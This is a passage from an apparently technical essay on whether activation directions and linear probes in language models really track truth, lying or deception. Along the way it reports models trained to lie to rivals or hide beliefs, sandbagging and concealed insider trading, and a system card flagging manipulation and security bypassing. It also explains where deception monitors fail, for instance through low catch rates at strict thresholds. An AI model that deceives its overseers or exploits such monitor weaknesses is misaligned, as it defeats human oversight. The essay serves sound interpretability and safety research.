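The diagonal shows how well each measure agrees with itself when repeated. The two methods agree moderately about X (0.57) and about Y (0.57), and more than scores that share neither concept nor method (0.22). But method 2's scores for X correlate more strongly with its scores for Y (0.68) than with method 1's scores for X. Campbell and Fiske thought this failure was typical of real tests. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with courtesy as measured by a word-association test.

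For directions, the method includes the wording of the texts, the layer and the search. A researcher could look for a truth direction and a sentiment direction with each of two wordings. If the truth and sentiment scores from one wording agree more closely than the truth scores from the two wordings do, the wording probably affects the scores more than the concept does.

A direction can correlate highly with a rival concept and still track the concept it is named after. In the running example, direction A has a correlation of 0.8 with Maria's answer only because she is usually right. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) notes that comparing correlations offers no principled threshold for how much overlap is too much. Holding the target concept fixed is more informative. Direction A gives the same score to all 500 questions whose true answer is "yes", while direction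 B gives one score to the 450 where Maria says "yes" and another to the 50 where she says "no".

### Perfect ranking with a proxy mixed in

*Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) applies this requirement to probes. Let T be 1 if a text has the target concept and 0 if it does not, and let N be 1 if the text has the proxy and 0 if it does not. The scores T and T + aN, where a is between 0 and 1, both have an AUROC of 1, because even with the second score, texts with the concept score at least 1 and texts without it score at most a. But only the second score changes when N changes and T does not.

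Klein uses three measures that can detect this dependence:

leakage = ½ × (|AUROC for N where T = 1, minus 0.5| + |AUROC for N where T = 0, minus 0.5|)

conflict accuracy = AUROC for T on texts where T and N differ

edit response = (average change in score when an edit switches only N)/(average score where T = 1 − average score where T = 0)

In the running example, T is 1 if the true answer is "yes" and N is 1 if Maria says "yes". The edit response is positive when the score moves towards the value of N that usually accompanies T = 1. Klein calculates the denominator on texts in which T and N are uncorrelated.

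| | A: score T | B: score N | Mixed: score T + 0.5N |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC on all 1,000 questions | 1 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Leakage | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Conflict accuracy | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Change when Maria's answer changes from "no" to "yes" | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Gap between T = 1 and T = 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Edit response | 0 | undefined | 0.5 |

B fails the conflict test. On the 100 questions that Maria gets wrong, it ranks every question whose answer is "no" above every question whose answer is "yes". The mixed score passes the same test perfectly, yet changing only Maria's answer moves it by half the gap between the classes. A threshold between 0.5 and 1 would still sort every question correctly, but a threshold of 1.25 would give "yes" only when the true answer is "yes" and Maria agrees.

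Each measure has a limitation. Leakage depends only on the ranking, so in this noise-free case it is at its maximum of 0.5 for any a above zero, whether the score depends on Maria slightly or totally. Klein points out that the score −N would have perfect conflict accuracy, although it would rank the full set badly. The edit response is unstable for a probe that barely separates the classes, and computing it for B would require dividing by zero.

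The earlier PCA blend, which gives Maria's answer to every question, is a worse mixture (a ≈ 1.24). Its conflict accuracy is 0, but its AUROC is still 0.99, because a pair of questions comes out in the wrong order only when Maria is wrong about both, which happens with probability 0.1 × 0.1. Reporting only the AUROC would make a direction that follows Maria look almost flawless.

### Equally accurate probes, unequal dependence on the proxy

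Klein measured how much this matters in two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. In each of four settings, Klein fitted 70 ordinary linear probes with labels, varying the layer and fitting method. The target and the proxy agreed in 90% of the training texts, as in the running example. The last two columns give the range of edit responses among probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best, within a margin of 0.01.

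| Texts | Target | Proxy | Edits accepted | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | 41% of 210 | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Biographies | Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 93% of 1,561 | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Amazon reviews | Negative opinion | Negation, such as "not" | 58% of 1,427 | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |
| Amazon reviews | Negative opinion | First person, such as "I" | 68% of 1,083 | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |

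In three of the settings, one probe could respond several times as strongly to the proxy as another that was equally accurate. With Qwen, rewriting only what a restaurant review said about the food moved some "service" scores more than 80% of the way to the other class. Some of the most accurate probes had a conflict accuracy below 0.5, so they tended to rank reviews describing bad service and good food above reviews describing good service and bad food.

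Probes with a higher AUROC were not reliably safer. The rank correlation between AUROC and edit response ranged from −0.61 to 0.38 across settings. Convergent evidence did not identify the safer probes either. The most accurate restaurant probes all responded about as strongly as they should when an edit changed the opinion of the service, but their responses to food edits ranged from −0.10 to 0.89 across training sets.

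These results depend on the edits changing only the proxy. People wrote the restaurant edits, and a language model wrote the others. Two language models compared the versions of each text without being told which was the original, and Klein kept an edit only if both judged that the target had not changed. One judge had also written the edits in three of the settings, which is a weakness. Klein tested the judges by planting errors in accepted edits. Reversed opinions passed both judges at most 8% of the time, and stronger or weaker opinions at most 18%. Two further models flagged 12–22% of the accepted negation edits for changing the opinion or a fact, or for leaving broken text. As a placebo, Klein replaced neutral words with synonyms. This moved scores very little, so the larger responses are not just a reaction to any edit. The ranking of the probes stayed similar when Klein included the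 rejected edits.

In ordinary Amazon reviews, negation is more common in negative reviews (64%) than in positive ones (30%), while the first person is about equally common in both. For the two Amazon settings, Klein selected training texts so that each feature had the same strong correlation with the target. The probes then depended at least as much on the first person as on negation, so the correlation in the training sample mattered more than the one in ordinary reviews.

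When the target and proxy were uncorrelated in the training texts, the average edit response in the biography and Amazon settings fell to between −0.08 and 0.08. In the restaurant reviews, it still reached 0.28 with Qwen. Klein attributes this to the activations representing opinions of service and food along similar directions, with cosine similarities of 0.65 to 0.83. If an edit moves the activation along the food direction, the score on the service direction also changes unless the probe corrects for the overlap. Opposite changes in individual reviews can also cancel out in the average. For Qwen's restaurant probes, the median average response was 0.07, but it was 0.25 when Klein ignored the sign of each change.

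Balanced data would not protect an unsupervised search in the same way. A supervised probe stops relying on Maria's answers when they no longer help it predict the labels. An unsupervised search has no labels, so it can return a direction that tracks her answer simply because that answer is prominent. This often happened with Alice's random opinions in Farquhar and colleagues' experiment.

A probe can learn a visual concept from images that do not contain it. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained a probe to recognise horses from an image network's activations, collected 50 images without horses that it mistook for horses, and trained a second probe on those instead. Across 148 concepts, probes trained this second way detected the real concept with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for ordinary probes. They take this as evidence that ordinary probes rely heavily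 on proxies. However, the first probe had seen horses and chose the images for the second, so the second may have partly copied it, which weakens the evidence.

### What it costs to remove a proxy

The easiest repair is to choose a different probe. Klein compared the usual choice, the probe with the highest AUROC on development data, with the probe that had the highest conflict accuracy. Klein then selected by conflict accuracy again, this time including a type of probe that erases the proxy before fitting. The table gives the average edit responses for Qwen.

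| Setting | Highest AUROC | Highest conflict accuracy | Highest conflict accuracy, erased probes included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Biographies | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Amazon, negation | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Amazon, first person | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

On average, choosing by conflict accuracy lowered the AUROC only slightly, by at most 0.012 without the erased probes and at most 0.007 with them. However, the proxy still had a considerable effect in the restaurant reviews.

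To erase a proxy, Klein compares texts that have it with texts that lack it, separately for each value of the target. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, and removing the component of every activation along that direction removes most of the proxy's linear trace. Keeping the target fixed matters. Suppose somebody doesn't know the true answers and simply removes from the mixed score everything that Maria's answer predicts. Write t and s for the true answer and Maria's answer, each coded as +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". Apart from its scale, the mixed score is t + 0.5s. Since t and s have a correlation of 0.8, the part predictable from s is 1.3s, and subtracting it leaves

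t + 0.5s − 1.3s = t − 0.8s

This remainder is uncorrelated with Maria's answer, but its correlation with the truth has fallen from 0.98 to 0.60. With labels for the truth, the researcher could hold t fixed, find that Maria's answer contributes only 0.5s, and recover t exactly.

*When Residualization Helps an Audit* (2026) reports the same trade-off in a simulation with a score made of a target, a proxy and noise. Subtracting the proxy removed more of the target when the two were more strongly correlated, so the score could stop predicting the proxy but also become a worse measure of the target. The paper therefore recommends reporting separately how well the score predicts the proxy and how well it measures the target.

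### Truth against the model's own answer

The rival can also be the answer the model is about to give. If a model usually answers correctly, a researcher has few chances to distinguish a direction that tracks truth from one that tracks the model's answer. Mallen and colleagues created such chances by training 96 "quirky" models, one for each combination of eight base models and 12 datasets. These models make systematic errors when the prompt mentions "Bob" but answer correctly when it mentions "Alice". In the addition task, for instance, when the prompt mentioned Bob, the model had to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high.

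Mallen and colleagues fitted probes on Alice's prompts, where the correct answer and the expected output were the same, and tested them on Bob's prompts, where the two differed. An AUROC of 1 on Bob's prompts meant that a probe followed the truth, and 0 meant that it followed Bob's errors. Probes at middle layers mostly followed the truth, while probes at later layers sometimes followed the output. They therefore used only Alice's prompts to choose a layer, taking the earliest one where a probe did nearly as well as the best probe.

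In the hardest test, the researchers fitted the probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. They measured how much each probe closed the gap between a floor of 0.53, from probes that predicted Bob's errors, and a ceiling of 0.87, from probes fitted on Alice's questions with correct labels. The best supervised method closed 75% of the gap, while CCS and the method based on PCA each closed 54%. When the researchers fitted the unsupervised methods on all the questions, including Bob's, these figures fell to 15% for CCS and 36% for PCA. Adding unlabelled data from an untrustworthy context therefore made these methods worse, although being able to use such data is supposed to be their advantage. However, unsupervised probes that did well on Alice's prompts rarely switched to following Bob's errors, which supervised probes sometimes did.

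*The Truth Was Never Gone* examines a probe fitted only where the model complies. In the paper's game, the system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report the bit to an ally and the opposite to a rival.

| Listener | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

With allies, the labels for the truth and for the prescribed answer are identical, which the paper calls perfect aliasing. A "truth probe" and a "prescribed-answer probe" fitted on these prompts would be the same probe, and testing it on other allies could not show which name is right. With rivals, each truth label is the reverse of the prescribed-answer label, so the two AUROCs must add up to 1. An AUROC of 0.01 for truth is also an AUROC of 0.99 for the prescribed answer, and it is not evidence that the model has lost or hidden the truth.

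The paper describes training Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to every rival. Each round used a random pair of letters for the two answers, so a probe could not succeed by reading which letter the model was about to output. At the final layer, probes fitted on allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for truth on rivals. Probes fitted on both allies and rivals reached 1.000 on the same activations. The probes fitted on both had about twice as many training examples, so the better labels may not explain all of the improvement, but the truth could clearly still be read from the activations.

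Probes fitted on compliant cases were not always reversed. In two other models that gave every rival the same answer, the probes fitted on allies had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. In another test, two probes for the same Llama model were both 100% accurate on allies under the same instructions, but their AUROCs on rivals were 0.080 and 0.986. One probe was fitted on texts with those instructions and the other on texts with a reference version. A researcher with data only from allies would have had no reason to prefer either probe.

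The prompt states the bit, so a probe may be detecting a copy of it instead of anything the model worked out. In a variant where the model had to infer the bit from two quantities and a rule, probes fitted on both listeners stayed at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24. This is evidence against simple copying, though the models lied less reliably in this variant.

A model's opinion of its answer is another rival to the answer's correctness. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) had four models answer mathematics problems and questions about film actors, then asked each model whether its own answer was correct. Lu recorded the activations before asking and kept only confident judgements. Lu took the direction from the average activation of wrong answers to that of correct ones in one subject, and tested it in the other subject on answers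 the model had misjudged. In all eight combinations of model and subject, the direction ranked wrong answers that the model endorsed above correct answers that it rejected, with AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.87.

Lu also estimated a direction for correctness while balancing the model's judgement. This direction still ranked the conflict cases in the wrong order in all eight tests. Overlap between the correctness and judgement directions could produce this result even if the activations contain a usable signal for correctness. Suppose correctness has strength 1 along a unit vector u, judgement has strength 2 along a unit vector w, and the cosine similarity between u and w is 0.6. A rejected correct answer then scores 1 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.2 along u, and an endorsed wrong answer scores +0.2. The direction u − 0.6w, which is orthogonal to w, would order them correctly. Lu notes that the experiments did not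 assess probes adapted to the task.

The right name for Lu's first direction depends on what the researcher wanted it to mean. It fails as a measure of correctness in exactly the cases where a check would be useful. Someone looking for what the model believes could count the same result as evidence for the direction, although Lu cautions that the judgements may reflect commitment to an answer as much as any monitoring of its correctness.

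### Rivals that nobody has named

A researcher can separate the target only from proxies that somebody has thought of. After ruling out Maria's answer, the researcher might test whether the score tracks how likely a statement sounds, how widely it is believed or whether the model would endorse it. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* compared the truth probe with a probe that separated false claims people of a past era believed from false claims they did not, and found the two nearly at right angles. This makes it less likely that the truth probe tracks what people of that era believed, but it could still track coherence or likelihood.

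The search cannot remove the unnamed rivals. *The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves this for an idealised case in which a target c and a proxy z are independent and normally distributed with the same spread. The mixtures (c + z)/√2 and (c − z)/√2 are then also independent and normally distributed with that spread, so a method that uses only the data cannot determine which pair is the original. The proof does not apply directly to yes/no features, which are not normally distributed, but the CCS theorems lead to a similar conclusion for yes/no questions.

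Li and colleagues propose a partial remedy in which a language model rewrites each text to remove the target concept and keep everything else. The researcher then subtracts the rewritten text's score from the original's. This cancels the effect of whatever the rewrite preserved, so the researcher doesn't need a list of proxies. The method suits a concept such as the novelty of a scientific paper, because the model can delete the claims of novelty. It is much harder to apply to truth, because a statement about a city has no version that keeps its content but is neither true nor false.

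All the measures except the edit response need labels for the target. To calculate conflict accuracy, a researcher needs the true answers to find the questions Maria gets wrong. The edit response needs no labels because it measures how far a score moves when the researcher changes Maria's answer but not the question. Without labels, though, the researcher has to divide by something other than the gap between true and false, such as the spread of the scores. This test can rule out a direction that tracks Maria's answer, but it can't show that a direction unaffected by her answer tracks the truth.

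A direction that passes the other tests may have been found without labels, but its name now depends on labelled examples. On questions that nobody can label, the name is justified only if the direction and its rivals behave as they did on the labelled questions. A probe fitted on allies and tested only on other allies would have met that standard until the first rival appeared.

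## Tests of directions said to show deception or intent

A direction named "deception" or "intent" is harder to check than one named "truth". To test a truth direction on a statement about Paris, a researcher can look up whether the statement is true. But whether the statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes, and whether it is deceptive also depends on what the speaker is trying to achieve. Researchers can't look up either of these for a language model.

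### Falsehood, lying, deception and intent

A falsehood is a statement that doesn't match the facts, whatever the speaker believes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the most widely accepted definition of lying is telling somebody something you believe to be false, intending them to believe it. *Lying and Deception* notes that several philosophers have argued that the intention isn't necessary. Researchers who build lie detectors for language models often leave the intention out too, and count any statement the model believes to be false as a lie.

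Intent is what a speaker is trying to bring about, so a speaker who intends to deceive is trying to give somebody a false belief. Deception in the strict sense also requires the attempt to succeed. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) gives a formal definition, in which S deceives T about a claim if S intentionally causes T's decision, T falsely believes the claim, and S does not believe it. Other researchers count the attempt alone as deception.

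These examples, of which the last three come from the encyclopedia, separate the four concepts:

| Example | False | Lie | Intent to deceive | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody gives the wrong opening time by mistake | yes | no | no | no |
| A prisoner invents a hiding place for his comrade, who happens to be there | no | yes | yes | no |
| Asked if she has seen her ex-boyfriend, Mary truthfully says he has been ill, to hide last night's date | no | no | yes | yes, if it works |
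| Pavel truthfully says he is going to Pinsk, hoping to be disbelieved, but his listener believes him | no | no | yes | no |

Acting and sarcasm also cause trouble for probes. An actor who speaks a false line isn't lying on the traditional definition, because the actor doesn't intend anyone to believe it. On the shorter definition, the line could count as a lie unless the researcher excludes fiction. Flagging the line may therefore be correct for a probe meant to detect known falsehoods but a false positive for one meant to detect deception.

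### Why the labels are hard to get

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) explain in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that observers who know two of three things about a creature (its beliefs, its desires and its actions) can often guess the third. Animals want food and safety, so their actions reveal something about their beliefs. A language model's beliefs and desires are both uncertain, and several combinations of them may fit the same words.

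Some behaviour that looks deceptive is a reflex. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators without thinking about what they believe, and a model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice may be similar. Smith and colleagues suggest changing what the listener appears to believe and checking whether the behaviour changes too, as it should if the model is trying to influence that belief.

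Role-play also makes deception hard to test for. MASK is a benchmark that tests whether models stay truthful under pressure. In one of its prompts, the model plays a Secret Service agent guarding a facility, and the President asks whether there has been a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it also described its own ramrod posture and unblinking gaze, which suggests that it was writing fiction. When asked who would write prompts like those in MASK, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

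A prompt can also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and then found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. By contrast, Gemini almost always stopped playing the MASK characters when told to stop role-playing. If the prompt really changed Gemini's belief about its identity, "I am Qwen" was false but not a lie.

These problems affect existing datasets. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, checked a dataset in which a model gives wrong answers to questions about hazardous subjects, supposedly to prevent harm. Their automated check disagreed with 34% of the "lie" labels and 13% of the "honest" labels.

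Some models write out their reasoning before answering, and if that reasoning states a plan to mislead the user, the answer can fairly clearly be labeled deceptive. But labels based only on written reasoning mark deceptive answers as honest when the model doesn't state its plan. A probe could then score well by detecting talk about deception instead of deception itself, and its score would not reveal this.

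### Probes that learn from instructions

Most directions named "deception" come from contrasting two instructions, or two answers to a question about the model itself. This is weak supervision, because the labels record which instruction or answer the researcher supplied, and nobody checks whether the model intended to mislead.

The best-known probes of this kind come from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025). Their main probe works as follows:

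1. Take a simple fact, such as one about the size of the blue whale.
2. Insert it as the model's reply to two instructions. One asks the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other replaces "honest" with "deceptive".
3. Record the activation at each token of the reply except the last five.
4. Fit a linear classifier that predicts which instruction came first.
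5. To score a new reply, average the classifier's scores over its tokens. Raise an alarm if the average is above a threshold that only 1% of ordinary harmless replies should exceed.

Leaving out the last five tokens hides how the sentence ends, so the probe can't learn whether the fact is true. The remaining words are the same under both instructions, and only the effect of the instruction differs. Suppose that effect is a sum of three parts,

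a + w + c

where a is an aim to mislead, w is the effect of having read the word "deceptive", and c is the effect of portraying a deceptive character. All three are present in every deceptive example and absent from every honest one. The classifier has no reason to prefer a, and more facts of the same kind won't give it one. An earlier method by Zou and colleagues applies PCA to the differences between such pairs. It has the same weakness, because the researcher's instructions still decide what differs.

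Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built two other probes. One was trained on short scenarios in which a character has a reason either to tell the truth or to deceive someone. The other uses a single question, "Are you being deceptive?", and subtracts the activation for "No" from the activation for "Yes". The researchers used the opposite sign from the one expected because it worked better in their tests.

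On a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the probes had reported AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999. The tests included cases in which a model hid insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation. These results are impressive given the probes' simple training data, and they show that the probes detect something these cases have in common.

The reported detection rates were less reliable. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code set the threshold from individual token scores pooled across replies, instead of from each reply's average score. When they corrected this, the share of deceptive replies caught on the role-playing dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%. Pooling gives long replies more weight, which can make the threshold too low. Suppose 98 harmless replies have 100 low-scoring tokens each, and two have five high-scoring tokens each. Only 0.1% of the tokens score high,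 so a threshold set at the top 1% of tokens falls among the low scores. Both short replies then exceed it, and the false alarm rate is at least 2% instead of the intended 1%. The correction doesn't affect the AUROCs, because they don't depend on a threshold.

### Honest texts that look deceptive

A direction that tracks intent to deceive should give a low score to a falsehood that isn't meant to fool anyone. In *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested the instruction probe and the role-play probe for this. They used versions that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had already trained. Every text in the test was honest in its context, so any text that a probe flagged as deceptive was a false positive.

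In some texts, the model completed a fact sarcastically or played a game called "Wrong Answers Only". In others, it spoke as an alien who had just reached Earth or as a medieval peasant with a peasant's beliefs. The researchers also reused deceptive replies from the role-play dataset but changed the setting, so that the model was an actor rehearsing a line, a translator or a writing assistant. In one prompt, the actor had to recite a student's excuse about a grandmother's surgery.

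| Honest text | False alarms, instruction probe | False alarms, role-play probe |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, wrong answers only, counterfactuals, recital | 87–100% | 87–100% |
| Medieval peasant | 4% | 96% |
| Alien, paraphrase, translation | below 36% | below 36% |

The recital and translation tasks reuse lies from the same dataset, so their results are useful to compare. The probes nearly always raised an alarm when an actor recited the lie, but much less often when a translator put it into Spanish. The presence of a lie in the reply therefore can't fully explain the alarms, and the way the prompt frames the reply seems to matter. This fits the instruction probe's training data. Both of its instructions begin with "Pretend", so the data has no examples that would help the probe distinguish pretending to deceive from deceiving.

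Gupta and colleagues conclude that these two probes don't detect intent to deceive, and may instead respond to role-play, incorrect facts or deception as a topic. They don't extend the conclusion to other probes or models. Their test measures only false alarms, so it doesn't contradict the high AUROCs from earlier tests, in which most of the honest replies may have looked less like deception than a rehearsal does.

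### Truth against likelihood, a persona's belief and obedience

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* tests whether probes track what a model says as a helpful assistant when it is playing a character who denies it. The dataset contains 8,916 replies from three models. In half of the replies, the model plays one of 15 characters, such as a flat-earther, an astronomer who believes the Sun circles the Earth, or a Party member from *1984*.

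At first, each true reply followed an ordinary assistant prompt and each false one followed a character prompt. A probe could get a perfect score by recognising the prompt. When the researchers placed both replies after the same character prompt, the instruction probe's AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.44, so the probe had apparently relied on the prompt.

Three further tests set truth against one rival at a time:

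- **Likelihood.** The prompt contains worked examples with wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewards them, so a wrong answer becomes the more probable continuation.
- **Persona's belief.** The model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13. The prompt does not tell the model to express this belief.
- **Obedience.** The model must add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The false answer "[11]" follows the instruction and the true answer "(13)" doesn't.

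These are the AUROCs for ranking true answers above false ones in Llama 3.3 70B:

| Probe | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Persona's belief | Obedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Role-play | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| "Did you lie?" follow-up | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
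| True and false statements | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Redesigned probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first three probes come from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, and the fourth from Cooney and colleagues. Every earlier probe failed at least one test. Nearly all of them failed the obedience test, including the one trained on simple true and false statements. Models usually learn to be honest, so a lie normally also breaks an instruction, and a probe can track either property. The self-description probe passed the obedience test but ranked every answer the wrong way round in the test of the persona's belief. Reversing its sign would correct that result but turn the 0.96 into 0.04.

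The researchers trained the redesigned probe on similar statements and on questions where the prompt orders the model to answer incorrectly. They supplied a correct and an incorrect answer to each question and labelled them accordingly. The correct answer disobeys the prompt and is very unlikely, since the model assigned the incorrect one more than 99% of the probability. A classifier that relied on obedience or likelihood would therefore mislabel these answers.

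Its perfect scores on the three rival tests are unsurprising, as the paper acknowledges, because its training data were designed to separate truth from those rivals. The result on the characters is better evidence because none of them appeared in the training data, but it partly repeats the other tests, since a true answer after a character prompt is again disobedient and unlikely. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on all three rivals but scored only 0.171 when both replies followed the same character prompt, so some unidentified rival must have lowered its score.

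The redesigned probe is best described as a truth probe. Its labels record whether an answer is correct, so it would presumably score a sarcastic falsehood much like a lie. That is acceptable if the probe is meant to protect users from false information, which is the paper's reason for counting a character's false statements as lies. But its scores would be weak evidence that the model intended to deceive anyone.

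### How much the choice of instruction matters

If a probe's training labels come from the instructions, rewording the instructions could change what the probe detects. For *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instruction pair, facts, layer and rule for choosing tokens. They calculated how much of the variation in AUROC each choice explained.

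| Choice | Share of variation, Gemma 2 9B | Share of variation, Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Training facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Which tokens to use | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The shares depend on the range of options tried. The researchers tried only three layers on Gemma, and the choice of layer might have mattered more if they had tried a wider range. But two researchers who both build a "deception" direction could clearly get very different results because they worded the instructions differently.

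Natarajan and colleagues take the result as evidence that the probes capture intent rather than content. It does show that the facts hardly matter, but it can't separate the effect of an intention from the effects of the instruction's wording and the character it describes, because these all change together. One of their examples suggests that the probe may respond to the role instead. The model played a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company and truthfully answered a question about the 737 MAX, but the standard instruction probe marked the answer as deceptive. The researchers suggest that the probe may mark honest answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie, which is also how the instruction probe behaved in the obedience test.

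They then wrote instruction pairs for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment, forgery and white lies, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. The standard probe had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, chosen on separate validation examples, averaged 0.721. Choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. The largest gain was on MASK questions about known facts, where the AUROC rose from 0.374 to 0.697 using the probe from the pair about lying under pressure.

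The figure of 0.797 overestimates what a user would get, because the researchers used the test labels to choose each probe. Even if 16 equally good probes had measured AUROCs that varied only by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.03, the best would score about 0.05 above the average. Two checks suggest that part of the gain is real. When the researchers chose the best probe on half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. On artificial datasets that each contained one known type of deception, the probe for that type scored higher than the standard probe in 12 of 16 cases. However, it was among the best three in only eight, so probes for other types often did better.

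The probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies gave very similar scores, with an average correlation of about 0.85. They may be six versions of one direction, so their names shouldn't be taken too literally. Cooney and colleagues also trained probes on Natarajan and colleagues' more varied data, using 31 models. The median balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, was 0.81, compared with 0.84 for the original probe. This didn't test matching, because they applied each probe to many kinds of lie at once.

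### Lies learned in training

All of these probes learned from prompts or supplied answers, but the most worrying lies might come from a model's training. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide something. One assumed the user was a woman. It chose feminine endings when translating a sentence about the user into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. Its written reasoning showed that it used the belief it denied, which makes "lie" a more reasonable label than in most earlier datasets.

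The instruction probe's median balanced accuracy was 0.85 on prompted lies but 0.52 on these models, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The "Did you lie?" probe fell from 0.81 to 0.65. The instruction probe's AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so it still ranked many lies above honest answers, but its threshold no longer separated the two well. It also did badly when a prompt rather than training made the model keep the secret about gender, so the kind of lie may matter more to this probe's accuracy than whether the lie came from training.

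A language model that read the written reasoning did best, scoring 0.82. It had an advantage because the researchers had used the same reasoning to verify that the models held the hidden beliefs, and had removed replies whose reasoning showed no clear sign of them. More encouragingly, across 31 models with up to a trillion parameters, all four methods they tested detected prompted lies better in more capable models.

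### The case for narrow probes

A probe can be useful without detecting deception in general. Natarajan and colleagues recommend that an organisation decide which kind of deception it is worried about, train a probe to detect that kind, and test it on similar cases. A bank that wants to catch a trading assistant hiding a trade doesn't need a probe that also recognises white lies. This approach resembles Williams and Lance's defence of classifications as "profitable or unprofitable". It is sound as long as the probe's name describes the narrower purpose.

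Cooney and colleagues similarly distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that a detector will be one useful tool among several, even if it responds to something merely correlated with lying, such as general misbehaviour. The strong hope is that it will support confident claims about a model's beliefs, such as a claim that the model is at least 95% likely not to believe it has a certain goal. They think current methods are far from achieving the strong hope, but they consider the weak one plausible. Detecting a correlate of lying is much less of a problem for the weak hope, provided that somebody has measured how well the detector works for its intended job.

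Even a narrow probe can miss many deceptive runs when false alarms are kept low. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsification by AI agents that use tools. Its AUROC was 0.979, but it caught only 56.8% of the deceptive runs when the threshold allowed 2% false alarms, and 18.9% when it allowed 1%. Gemini produced the runs, but the probe read the activations of another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the transcripts. The probe could therefore detect only what the transcripts revealed, not an intention inside Gemini. That may be enough for someone who just wants to find falsified work.

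When deception is rare, even a low false alarm rate can make most alarms false. Suppose 10 of 10,000 replies are deceptive, and a probe catches 73.2% of them with a false alarm rate of 1%. It will catch about 7 deceptive replies and flag about 100 honest ones, so only about one in 15 alarms will be correct. The probe could still save time for someone who reads every flagged reply, but it would be a poor basis for shutting a system down automatically.

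A narrow probe also misses other dangers. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, argues that a model that believes its harmful aim is right may show no deception signal, because harmful intent and deception are different concepts.

### Deception features in a system card

Anthropic has used such directions to choose transcripts for closer inspection. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a safety report, has a section on monitoring the model's activations during training. According to *Section 4b*, an online summary of the card, an automated system flagged transcripts using SAE features for deception, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) and other concepts. *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same set of notes, adds that the system searched for feature activity in the 99th percentile, and that the flagged transcripts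 included episodes of strategic manipulation and of bypassing security.

Finding such episodes is a check on the features and supports using them to choose which transcripts to review. But a percentile threshold always selects some transcripts, even if the feature tracks something else. A stronger check would have reviewers read the flagged transcripts mixed with a random sample, without knowing which were which. This would show how much better the feature is than chance at finding deception, and how much it misses.

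The notes also describe steering experiments. Adding directions for positive emotions to the activations made destructive actions more common, and adding directions for negative emotions made them less common. These results are evidence that the emotion directions affect behaviour, but they don't test the deception features.

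## Whether changing the direction changes behaviour in the way the concept predicts

The tests so far, which compare a direction's scores with texts and labels, can't show that the model uses the direction, because an activation can carry information that later layers ignore. Suppose the first entry of an activation is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, but every later layer multiplies that entry by zero. A probe that reads the entry would classify every statement correctly, yet changing the entry would never change the output. To find out whether a model uses a direction, researchers change the activation while the model is running and observe the effect on its output.

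### Steering, ablation and patching

Three interventions are common. Each changes an activation h along a direction d of length one.

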